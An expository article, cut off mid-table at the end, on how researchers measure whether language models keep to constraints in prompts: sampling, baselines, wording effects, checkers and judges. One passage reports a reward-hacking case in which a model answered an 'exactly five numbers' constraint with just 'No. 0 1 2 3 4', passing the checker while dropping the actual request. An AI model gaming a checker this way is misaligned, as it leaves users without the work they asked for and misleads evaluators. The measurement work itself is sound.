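# Prompt constraints in open text generation: how well language models keep to them, and how to measure it

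## What prompt constraints are and what it means to bound a model with them

A prompt constraint is a requirement, written into the prompt in ordinary language, that a language model's text must meet, such as being fifty words long, having a sad tone or not mentioning Paris. People include such constraints in most requests for open-ended generation, which is writing for which many different texts would be acceptable, such as a story, an email or an essay. Testers can't check a story against a correct answer, as they can with a factual question, so whether it keeps to its constraints is often the only thing about it they can judge clearly.

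Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named the subject in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*. They worked mainly with text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most earlier analyses of open-ended writing had scored general qualities such as grammar, coherence and toxicity, but a text can do well on all of these and still ignore the prompt. To find out which prompts a model can and can't handle, Lu and colleagues sorted prompts by the constraints in them.

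### Taking a prompt apart

Their example, "Create a short and funny joke about research", contains four constraints. The output must be a joke, which is a constraint on document type. It must be short, which is a structural constraint, meaning a requirement on length, layout or format regardless of content. It must be funny, which is a stylistic constraint, meaning a requirement on manner, including tone, mood, genre and reading level. And it must be about research, which constrains the subject. The example has no negative constraint, which is an instruction to leave something out, but adding "no puns" would supply one.

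On this view, every prompt is just a combination of constraints. But a test has to keep one part of the prompt fixed while another varies, so *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits the prompt into a request x and a constraint c. For the joke, x might be "write a joke about research" and c might be "short" or "funny". The tester chooses where to split the prompt, and this choice matters because the test will score c and may well leave x unscored.

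Lu and colleagues use the word "bound" in two senses. A constraint bounds the output, as when "in fewer than 1000 words" rules out any text of 1000 words or more. A series of tests bounds the model by finding where it keeps to its constraints and where it stops doing so. Testers find the second kind of bound by varying the first, for instance by raising the required number of words from five to ten to twenty and noting when the outputs start to miss it. The limit on the output is set before the model writes anything, but the model's own limit is estimated from samples and can be wrong.

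### How a model gets from prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Australia?", for which a well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

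Temperature is a setting, T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw:

p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ_u exp(s(u)/T)

where s(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the formula gives them about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At T = 0.5 the top token rises to 88% and the last falls to 0.2%; at T = 2 the three stand at 55%, 33% and 12%. Always taking the top token goes by the name of greedy decoding. In prose the effect is easy to see. For the opening "Once upon a time", *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows a kingdom with a wise and just king at temperature 0.3, and rivers running backwards at 1.0.

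A model that has only been trained on web text continues whatever text it is given. Given "Write a sad poem", it may well continue with more homework assignments. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on human preferences between responses, so that it treats a requirement in the prompt as something to follow rather than text to continue. Lu and colleagues ran a handful of their prompts on three large public models of the time, OPT, BLOOM and GLM. Between 53% and 71% of the outputs were degenerate, for example a repetition of the prompt, while text-davinci-002 produced no degenerate outputs. They suspect noisier training data and the lack of instruction tuning, but did not test which of the two was the cause.

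### Compliance as a probability

Let V(y) be a function that returns 1 if the output y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The compliance rate is then

p = P(V(y) = 1), where y is sampled from M(· | x, c)

and M(· | x, c) is the distribution of texts that the model produces, at given settings, from a prompt with task x and constraint c. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so in practice a tester samples some number of outputs and reports the share for which V is 1.

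For some constraints, V is one line of code. *VerIF* (2025) gives a function for "no more than 800 words" that splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 800. A program that decides by fixed rules like this is called a checker. No such code exists for "sad" or "funny", where V usually applies a cut-off to a graded score. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) collects graded scores, some from code and some from a language model acting as judge, and converts them to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) accept a story's ending as positive only if a sentiment scorer rates it above 0.98. Changing the cut-off changes the compliance rate even if the model stays the same.

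A compliance rate also needs a baseline, which is how often the model meets the constraint without being given it. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with no prompt. The string "amazing" appeared with probability 0.0023, or about once in 435 samples, which is the baseline for a constraint to include it. For a negative constraint, the baseline can be very high. If 99% of a model's stories about a dog leave out Paris anyway, a 99% compliance rate for "do not mention Paris" is no evidence that the instruction had an effect.

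V is computed from y without using x, so a response can comply and still answer the request badly. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request without a constraint, and its response averaged 9.33 out of 10 from three model judges. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". V is 1 for this response, but the judges gave it 2.00. Whether a text is any good as a joke or an explanation therefore has to be measured separately from compliance.

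### Why a prompt guarantees nothing

The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every text, including those that break the constraint. Adding "do not mention Paris" to the prompt changes the scores and can make "Paris" very improbable, but not impossible.

Training has the same limit. Kim and colleagues imagine someone who wants a model that never produces the token "bad". This person samples a large set of texts, removes every text that contains "bad" and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The new model will produce the token less often, but still with a probability above zero.

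A small chance of breaking a rule at each token adds up over a long text. Suppose an instruction lowers the chance of a forbidden word to one in a thousand at each token. If the chances are independent, a 500-token text avoids the word with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, so roughly two texts in five break the rule.

Many systems, however, do not sample from the full distribution. They keep only the k most probable tokens, or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and set the probability of the rest to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes both methods. Truncation can therefore make a forbidden token impossible at a given step. But it removes tokens only for being improbable, whether or not the prompt forbids them, so "Paris" may well remain where it is the obvious next word.

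Constrained decoding applies the constraint before the model draws each token. A program works out which tokens could legally continue the text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decode-Time Grammars* that prompting and fine-tuning only change the probabilities of possible continuations, while constrained decoding removes some of them. The method has drawbacks, and it needs a rule that a program can apply to unfinished text, such as the grammar of a data format, so it can't enforce an instruction like "Make it sad".

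Masking can also produce a different mix of texts from keeping only the compliant ones among those the model would have written anyway. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes this point formally. Suppose 60% of a model's texts open with token A and 40% with token B, and that 1% of the A texts and all of the B texts comply. Only about 1.5% of the compliant texts then open with A. If a mask allows A, however, 60% of texts will still open with it, and the mask will have to make them comply at later tokens. Sampling until V(y) = 1 gives compliant texts in their natural proportions, but it takes 1/p attempts on average, which was 435 for "amazing".

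### Control before prompting

Until about 2020, a plain request did not reliably steer a language model, so researchers built the control into the model or the sampling. CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce in 2019, was trained on text with a label, or control code, at the start of each sequence. The codes were based on the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, Horror and Legal. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider with the code Horror, and about a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 with the code Reviews.

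CTRL users could ask only for things that had a control code. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counted around 50 codes and, when comparing its own system with CTRL on seven topics, found none for military or space. Codes were also of little use for specifying what to leave out, an objection Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) raised in *GeDi*.

GeDi left the large model unchanged and guided its sampling of each token. A small model with control codes computed how probable the text so far would be, with each candidate token added, under a wanted code (say, positive) and under its opposite. Bayes' rule turned the two numbers into a probability that the text belonged to the wanted class. The system raised this class probability to a power above 1 to strengthen its effect, multiplied it by the large model's probability for the token, and rescaled the results. With a guide of 345 million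 parameters and a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion, generation took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 for the earlier Plug and Play method. The codes could now also steer text away from an unwanted attribute. But the method still required training the guide on labelled text and access to the large model's token probabilities.

GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned models that followed let users write their requirements directly in the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested prompts alone because the older methods need a matching set of constrained texts and a change to the architecture, and because they wanted to see how a model handles constraints as users naturally phrase them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) adds that a prompt can include a complicated constraint without further training or data. However, users who rely on prompts give up direct control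 over the model's probabilities.

### "Cannot" and "did not this time"

A failed output shows that the model did not comply on that occasion, not that it cannot comply. People who worked with GPT-3 noticed this difference early. The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists more ordinary explanations for a single failure: an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording, or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

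Gemma-2B produces the word "amazing" at a rate of 0.0023 per sample, so the probability that a hundred samples in a row all lack it is about 79%. Someone who looked at those hundred texts might conclude that the model cannot write the word. Yet when Kim and colleagues asked for it in the prompt, it became common without any training, although the texts also became more alike and the word clustered near the beginning. The ability was latent, in the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), meaning that a suitable prompt could bring it out.

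Testing more samples makes it less likely that a model's failures are due to chance. If all ten outputs fail, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence; if all of a hundred fail, that upper limit drops to 3%. But the failures could still be due to a bad prompt, since every sample shares it, so the tester also has to vary the wording.

A single compliant output needs the same caution, because it proves that compliance is possible but may have been a fluke. For reasoning problems, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success. A task counts as statistically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and the model solves it reliably above the higher one. The wide range between them covers tasks that the model sometimes solves, so it would be imprecise to say simply that it can or cannot do them.

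Lu and colleagues do not always keep to this distinction. They write that GPT-3 "cannot write prosaically or functionally about *sunsets*". The evidence for "prosaically" is ten outputs from one prompt. Human raters scored these 0.07 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, which is a middling score, and some of the ten may have been quite prosaic. The data support the narrower claim that text-davinci-002, given that prompt at a temperature of 0.7, did not reliably produce prosaic writing about sunsets.

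## Choosing constraints and writing the test prompts

To support a claim about more than one prompt, a tester needs several prompts that share a constraint but differ in other respects. The tester first picks one constraint and defines success and failure, then writes a base prompt, varies its wording and subject, and samples several outputs from each version. Lu and colleagues used roughly this method, and most of their choices are still worth copying.

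### Picking a constraint and defining success

Lu and colleagues wanted constraints that a single prompt could test, with clear definitions of success and failure. They focused on style and structure because nearly every request constrains one or the other, and because earlier work had found both hard for models.

The list of seven style features comes from readers' advisory, the branch of library work that recommends books to readers based on differences in how the books are written.

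| Feature | What it describes | Values in the base prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | How complex and detailed the language is | Functional, flowery |
| Tone | The author's attitude to the topic | Dramatic, humorous, optimistic, sad |
| Mood | How the text makes the reader feel | Angry, fearful, happy, sad |
| Characterization | How the story presents its characters | Direct, indirect |
| Pacing | How fast the story moves | Fast, slow |
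| Plot | The outline of events | Seven basic plots, such as The Quest and Rags to Riches |
| Genre | The category of story | Historical, literary and science fiction, mystery, dystopian, horror |

Lu and colleagues dropped the other two entries on the library list: "special topics", which is a constraint on subject, and "frame", which they regarded as an extension of tone.

The structural constraints are based on what a user might plausibly ask for, and they fall into three classes. Numerical constraints set a length of five, ten or twenty words, sentences or paragraphs. Descriptive constraints use an adjective, such as "brief" or "in-depth". Formatting constraints specify a type of document with a familiar layout, and the tests covered code, emails and academic papers.

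Success is easy to define for a constraint like "five words" and much harder for one like "humorous". Lu and colleagues wrote a short definition of each style and showed it to the people who rated the outputs. They defined a humorous tone, for instance, as "light, playful, and funny". For academic papers, they required only some division into sections, such as an abstract and an introduction. GPT-3 did not produce comedies and tragedies in the classical sense, so they loosened those two definitions to include stories that were simply funny or sad. Most users may well mean this by the words, but loosening a definition to fit the outputs inflates the score. It's safer to settle the definition before sampling and to report any later change.

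Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, describes a stricter selection process for constraints that a checker can score. She assessed candidates in four stages, which covered whether a fixed rule could score the constraint, what range its numbers should have, how well it combined with other constraints, and how it did in a pilot run. The range matters even when testing a single constraint. When Vasileva bans a letter, she picks one ranked 5th to 15th by frequency in English. A ban on "e" would be very hard to keep to, and many short texts have no "z" anyway, so neither ban would show much about a model.

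### Writing the base prompt and varying it

Lu and colleagues wanted base prompts to be simple, natural and useful. The one for mood is "Write a passage about love that makes the reader feel sad", with "angry", "fearful" or "happy" in the other versions. They did not tune the wording for the model, since users don't do that either. Their scores measure how text-davinci-002 handled plain requests, and a tuned prompt might have scored higher.

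They then varied the wording ("Write a passage about love with a sad mood") and the subject (life or humanity instead of love), mostly changing one thing at a time. Mood had four wordings and three subjects, which makes six prompts per mood if each variation changes only one part of the base prompt, and twelve if every wording is paired with every subject. They ran all the combinations only where early trials suggested that a pairing mattered, as it did for writing style and subject.

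Testing only some combinations of prompt elements can miss a failure that occurs in just one of them. When Lu and colleagues asked for "Python code that plays the game of war", nine out of ten outputs listed the steps of the card game and contained no code. This happened only when the prompt combined the verb "write", Python and that game. They caught it because they had tested every combination of two verbs, two languages and two tasks.

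The subject of a prompt has to allow the kind of writing the constraint asks for. Lu and colleagues chose love, life and humanity for tone and mood because people write about them in many different moods. For writing style they chose sunsets, strawberries and writing a paper, which range from a subject that invites flowery prose to one that invites plain prose. They also tried Elon Musk as a subject for length constraints, but whenever they asked for longer text, the model reproduced the same section of his Wikipedia page, so they excluded named people and other entities.

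A prompt variant is most informative if it changes only one thing. One of the length prompts reads "Write a sentence with five words about love", and its variant reads "Write a sentence about love with 5 words". The variant moves the length constraint to the end and writes the number as a digit. If the two prompts had different compliance rates, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

### How many outputs, and at what settings

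Lu and colleagues sampled ten outputs from text-davinci-002 for each of the 288 prompts in the full set. They used a fairly high temperature of 0.7 to get varied outputs, and a high limit of 1,024 tokens to avoid cutting texts short.

Ten outputs from the same prompt give a tester less information at a low temperature, because they vary less. At 0.4, the ten passages for "Write a humorous passage about love" had only two different openings, each used five times. Raters gave the passages with one opening an average of −0.13 on a scale from −2 to 2, and those with the other an average of 1.4. The tester in effect had two texts, and the overall average depended on how often each came up. At temperature zero all ten outputs might be the same, so the variety has to come from the prompts.

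Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their list of constraints is incomplete, and they built it by imagining users' requests rather than studying real ones. Their style scores reflect the perceptions of a small group of paid raters. The experiments do not establish which part of a model's training caused a failure. They ran the full set of prompts only on GPT-3 and tested the other models on just a handful.

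### The control prompt

To measure the baseline, the tester needs a control prompt, which is the same prompt without the constraint. The model, settings and definition of success stay the same. If the compliance rate is p₁ with the constraint and p₀ without it, the effect of the instruction is p₁ − p₀.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested four small models of the time on 163 prompts, with and without format constraints such as writing in lower case, using no commas or wrapping the whole response in quotation marks. The models complied 60% to 90% of the time when the prompt included the instruction and about 10% of the time when it didn't, for instance because a rephrased sentence happened to have no comma. The 10% is an average over very different constraints. A model will often write a sentence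 without commas by chance, but it will rarely produce valid JSON, a data format with strict rules, unless asked. Compliance without the instruction therefore needs to be measured separately for each constraint.

A compliance test can run each prompt with and without the constraint, and the two versions should otherwise be identical. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on every prompt under both a baseline instruction to answer with exactly one English word and a negative instruction. The model gave 16 answers to each version, for a total of 40,000 under the negative instruction alone. *RealControlBench* (2026) builds matched pairs by appending an instruction like "Answer in lowercase" to a question and keeping the original question as the other version. It uses the pairs to locate the instruction in the model's internal activity rather than to test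 compliance.

Controls also help in choosing a subject, since a high p₀ leaves the instruction little room to improve compliance. Someone testing "do not mention Paris" will learn more by asking for a guide to a weekend in France than for a story about a dog.

All of Lu and colleagues' prompts for tone and mood name a tone or a mood, so their data don't include passages on the same subjects written without that constraint. High ratings for optimistic passages about love may therefore partly reflect how people usually write about love. For plot and genre, they added prompts with no subject, but these still include the constraint, so they don't provide this comparison either.

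### One requirement in several wordings

Benchmarks usually express a constraint in one fixed sentence. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether its wording matters. Their test suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. For every request, they changed only the sentence that states the length. A checker counted the words in the complete visible output.

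Zhan and colleagues ran 13 models from seven providers in June 2026 and collected three outputs for each combination of model, request and wording. Their main figures leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers averaged fewer than four words regardless of the requested length. The team could not rule out that their own software had failed to capture the full answers. The remaining 11 models produced 3,300 outputs per wording.

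| Wording | Compliance rate, 11 models |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

A benchmark that used the last sentence as its template would have measured little more than half the compliance of one that used "exactly N words".

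The obvious suspect is negation, which language models have long handled badly. But "Do not fail to answer" contains two negatives and did as well as the plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues then ran a control panel on nine of the models, in which three of the four sentences were affirmative. (These controls reword the constraint and do not remove it.)

| Wording | Compliance rate, 9 models |
|---|---|
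| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The third sentence contains no negative, yet it lowered compliance by 18.2 points and came within three points of the "avoid" sentence. Negation alone therefore can't be the cause. The actual cause is unknown because the sentences differ in several ways, including length, syntax and the position of the number.

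Models also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with "exactly N words" and 83.0% with the "avoid" sentence, but only 35.7% when the number came at the end of an affirmative sentence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding rates were 49.3%, 5.0% and 21.7%. Because the hardest wording differs between models, a tester can't pick one and use it alone.

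To check whether the awkward sentences were simply unclear, Zhan and colleagues asked five annotators whether each of six wordings required exactly N words. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, for every length they saw. The models' compliance with it was still 12.2 points lower than with the plain sentence.

The wording also changed which model ranked first. The most disruptive sentence was "Use no word count except N", with 18.7% compliance. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth under this wording, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. Of the 54 pairs of models that did not tie, 13 (24.1%) swapped order relative to the plain sentence. Some of the failures look like misreadings. For example, when asked for the chemical symbol of gold in five words, GPT-5.5 answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." under the plain wording and "Au" under the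 "no word count except" wording.

Smaller panels of models were tested on other constraints. When six models had to use a given keyword exactly once, they complied 77.4% of the time with a positive wording, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" sentence. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the rates were much closer, at 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6%. For strict JSON output the order reversed, with "avoid" at 20.6% and the positive wording at 13.1%. The reversal is weak evidence because it comes mostly from GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 7% to 55%.

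WISE covers only a small part of open-ended generation. The exact-count answers were 5 to 12 words long, so the results may not carry over to a 500-word essay. All of the count experiments had a 120-token cap, and Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it had little chance to draft an answer and count the words before replying. Models that reason first might be less sensitive to wording. The study also used only English. Still, it shows that a score from a single template depends partly on the template, and Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the worst score across several wordings.

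### Small changes to the whole prompt

Besides rewording a constraint, real users change the number in it or add another request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023 with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that code can check.

A language model wrote nine variants of every prompt. Three rephrase the prompt. Another three add a constraint that is compatible with the original ones and that the checker does not test. The last three change the original requirement, for instance from at least 400 words to around 450, and the checker's settings change to match. Where a constraint has no number to adjust, as with JSON, these three change the task instead. Each prompt and its variants form a group, and a model gets credit for the group only if it passes all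 ten.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the groups, a relative fall of 18.3%. This was the smallest fall among the 46 models. The largest fall was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Sensitivity doesn't explain the whole fall, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one even if the variants are no harder than the original. A model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9% would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated in the same groups. Most of the variants also change more than the wording. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the groups on the original and its three rephrasings alone, compared with 88.7% for the changed requirements and 86.5% for the added constraints.

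In a pilot experiment for the same study, Dong and colleagues varied only the word count in the prompt. They turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and asked Qwen3-8B for every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, as a minimum, a maximum and an approximate target. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. A test at one length can therefore give an unusually good or bad result, and testing a few neighbouring values is an easy precaution.

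Variants written by a model need checking because a careless rephrasing may drop the constraint or add one that contradicts it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini inspect the variants and included the checker's source code in its prompt to show exactly how the scoring worked. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed cases. It also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts, many of which turned out to be wrong or ambiguous, so published prompts are worth checking too.

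### A small test, worked through

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can keep the word "water" out of a short story. The tester first defines failure as a story that contains "water" or "waters" as a whole word, in any capitalisation, while "waterfall" is allowed. The base prompt is "Write a short story about a fishing trip. Do not use the word 'water'." The tester then words the constraint in two other ways, "Leave out the word 'water'" and "The word 'water' must not appear", and adds two other subjects, a desert crossing and a school exam. Three wordings and three subjects make nine prompts, and ten samples of each give 90 outputs. Three control prompts, one for each subject, ask only for the story and add 30 more.

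The numbers below are invented. Each is the number of stories out of ten without the word.

| Prompt | Fishing trip | Desert crossing | School exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (control) | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| "Do not use the word" | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| "Leave out the word" | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| "The word must not appear" | 8 | 3 | 10 |

Comparing each subject with its control shows what the instruction achieved. For the fishing trip, compliance rose from 1 in 10 to 26 in 30, so the model clearly responded to the instruction. All the exam stories complied, but they provide almost no evidence of the instruction's effect, because nine in ten would have left the word out anyway. The overall rate of 76 in 90, or 84%, includes those easy stories and would drop if a river cruise replaced the exam.

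The three wordings have totals of 28, 27 and 21 out of 30. Nearly all of the difference comes from the desert stories, so the low total for "must not appear" doesn't show that it is a poor wording in general. It did about as well as the others for the fishing trip. If the tester had changed one thing at a time from the base prompt, they would never have tried "must not appear" with the desert stories.

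The ten samples within a cell show only roughly whether a failure is regular or occasional. Three failures out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. More samples from the same prompt would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show whether the model has trouble with deserts or with thirsty characters in general. To find that out, the tester should next write prompts about a shipwreck or a drought.

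## Checking the outputs and reading the score

Each output has to be scored on whether it satisfies the constraint. A checker can do this for word counts and forbidden words, and people can do it for tone. A model judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's output satisfies a constraint, can attempt both. All three make mistakes, and these affect the compliance rate. Even with perfect scoring, the rate might change with other outputs and prompts, so the tester also has to estimate by how much.

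### Deciding what to count

Most readers would count five words in the sentence "Don't re-read it – it's well-known." A checker that splits the text at spaces counts six, because the dash has a space on each side. A checker that counts unbroken runs of letters and digits gets nine, because it splits words at apostrophes and hyphens. The difference rarely matters for a constraint like "at least 400 words", but it can decide whether an output meets "exactly ten words".

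Markup causes similar trouble. Models often format their text in Markdown, which marks headings with number signs and bold type with asterisks. A checker that splits at spaces counts the "##" in front of a heading as a word. The tester also has to decide whether a heading, or an opening like "Here is your story:", counts towards a limit of 100 words. Either choice is defensible, but the tester should make it before sampling and, where possible, state it in the prompt.

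The IFEval benchmark, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), often puts the counting rule in the prompt. Under one constraint, the model must separate paragraphs with three asterisks, and under another, with two line breaks. Titles go in double angle brackets. The checker only has to look for these marks. However, the prompts sound less like ordinary requests, and a response with five obvious paragraphs fails if it lacks the required asterisks. The model did ignore an instruction, but that isn't evidence that it can't write five paragraphs.

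Checkers also have bugs. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, wrote their own version of IFEval's 25 checks and compared it with the original code. Their version mishandled the paragraph separator, did not detect the language of a response, and had only a broken placeholder for the check on repeating the prompt, so they went back to the original code. A tester who has to write a new checker can catch such faults by running it on texts with known answers, including near misses, and by reading some of the outputs it passed and some it failed.

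An empty response or a page of gibberish satisfies "do not mention Paris". The report on *Jais 2* (2026), a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, therefore adds requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. A response scores zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it satisfies.

### Strict and loose scores

A simple text match fails some responses that a person would accept. For example, a model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute two scores. For the strict score, they check the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, they also check versions with the asterisks removed, the first line deleted (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line deleted (often "Hope it helps."),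 or any combination of these edits. This gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them satisfies the constraint.

Loose scoring passes some responses that break a constraint. If the limit is 50 words, a 58-word response passes as long as its first line has at least eight words and more text follows. A response with a forbidden word can also pass if the word occurs only in the first line. And because the program tests each constraint separately, a response can pass two constraints on two different versions when no single version satisfies both. Zhou and colleagues recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one. The loose score makes most sense for fixed phrases, where bold type is harmless, and least for maximum lengths and negative constraints.

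Many IFEval prompts contain two or three constraints, so there is a second choice to make. The per-constraint rate is the share of single constraints that the model satisfied, and the all-constraints rate is the share of outputs that satisfied every constraint in the prompt. Together with strict and loose scoring, this gives four scores for one run. Zhou and colleagues collected these in August and November 2023:

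| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |
| Per-constraint, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| All-constraints, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| All-constraints, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |

Reported IFEval scores of 85% and 77% for GPT-4 may come from the same outputs. Mixing strict and loose scores can also reverse a ranking. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPT-4o 83.7% strict and 88.4% loose, and the smaller GPT-4o mini 81.0% strict and 83.9% loose. GPT-4o mini would rank slightly higher if its loose score were compared with GPT-4o's strict score.

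### Human raters

For the styles in their study, Lu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the outputs. Three workers rated each one. They saw the prompt, a definition of the style and the response, and rated how far they agreed that the response fulfilled the prompt in a given respect, such as tone, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). Workers reported any other failures, such as inconsistencies, in a separate question, and Lu and colleagues told them not to let these affect the style rating. Without this separation, a rater might give a sad but clumsy story a low rating for sadness.

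To screen workers, Lu and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks and five correct answers out of six on a test with easy examples. They also labelled about one task in a hundred themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for matching those labels. Even so, the raters agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

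α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For ratings on a numerical scale, D_o is usually the average squared difference between two ratings of the same output. D_e is the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole pool. If raters always agree, D_o is zero and α is 1. If ratings of the same output differ as much as ratings picked at random, α is 0. An α of 0.31 means that disagreement about the same output is 69% of what chance would give. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an α of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when α is between 0.667 and 0.8.

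Ratings with a low alpha can still be useful, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard approximation, estimates the reliability of an average of k raters as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). With an alpha of 0.31, three raters reach about 0.57, and nine would be needed to reach 0.8. Each prompt in the study also had ten outputs, so its score is an average of 30 ratings. That is enough to separate an optimistic tone, with a mean of 1.58 across prompts, from a humorous one, with a mean of −0.11. The three ratings of a single passage are much less useful for deciding whether it is funny.

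Alpha can also be low because the outputs are all alike. If nearly every passage in a sample is clearly sad, two random ratings will be close, so D_e is small and a few stray ratings lower alpha even though the raters mostly agree. Raters may also have different senses of humour, and training or screening won't make them agree. Looking at the individual ratings usually shows which of these is the problem.

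A mean rating doesn't show how many outputs met the constraint. Ten outputs rated 0 have the same mean as five rated 2 and five rated −2, but in the second case half of the outputs clearly succeed. To get a compliance rate, the tester needs a rule for which outputs pass, such as "at least two of the three raters agree that the text is humorous", and should report the mean alongside the rate.

### Model judges

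Model judges are cheap and fast and can assess tone, so testers often use them for everything. Many earlier tests of judges asked them to choose the better of two responses. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, point out that this differs from checking compliance, since the better response may still violate a constraint. They built a dataset, VIFBench, in which a judge has to decide whether a single output satisfies its whole instruction.

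VIFBench contains 820 instruction-output pairs, all for English writing tasks. Each instruction combines two to ten constraints, including at least one that code can check, such as a word count or a keyword, and at least one about tone or topic. Su and colleagues left out qualities like clarity and fluency because people disagree about them too much. They had a model write an output for each instruction, inspected it, and regenerated it until it complied. They then created violations by altering instructions so that the existing outputs no longer satisfied them. The final set has 391 compliant pairs and 429 non-compliant ones, with a label for every constraint.

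They first tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as an ordinary judge with one compliant and one non-compliant example in its prompt. It wrongly failed only two of the 391 compliant outputs, but it wrongly passed 347 of the 429 violations. It would therefore have reported a compliance rate of 90% when the true rate was 48%. It was particularly weak on word counts, which it tended to estimate instead of counting the words, so it passed outputs that had the right topic and tone but the wrong length.

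Su and colleagues use the F1 score as their main measure, and this makes the plain judge look better than it was. F1 combines two shares: how many of the outputs that the judge passed really comply (precision), and how many of the compliant outputs it passed (recall). GPT-4.1 scored 69.1%. But a judge that passed every output without reading it would have scored 64.6% on the same data. The counts of false passes and false fails are more informative, and they make it possible to compare other ways of using the same model:

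| Method, all with GPT-4.1 | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) | Compliance rate it would report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
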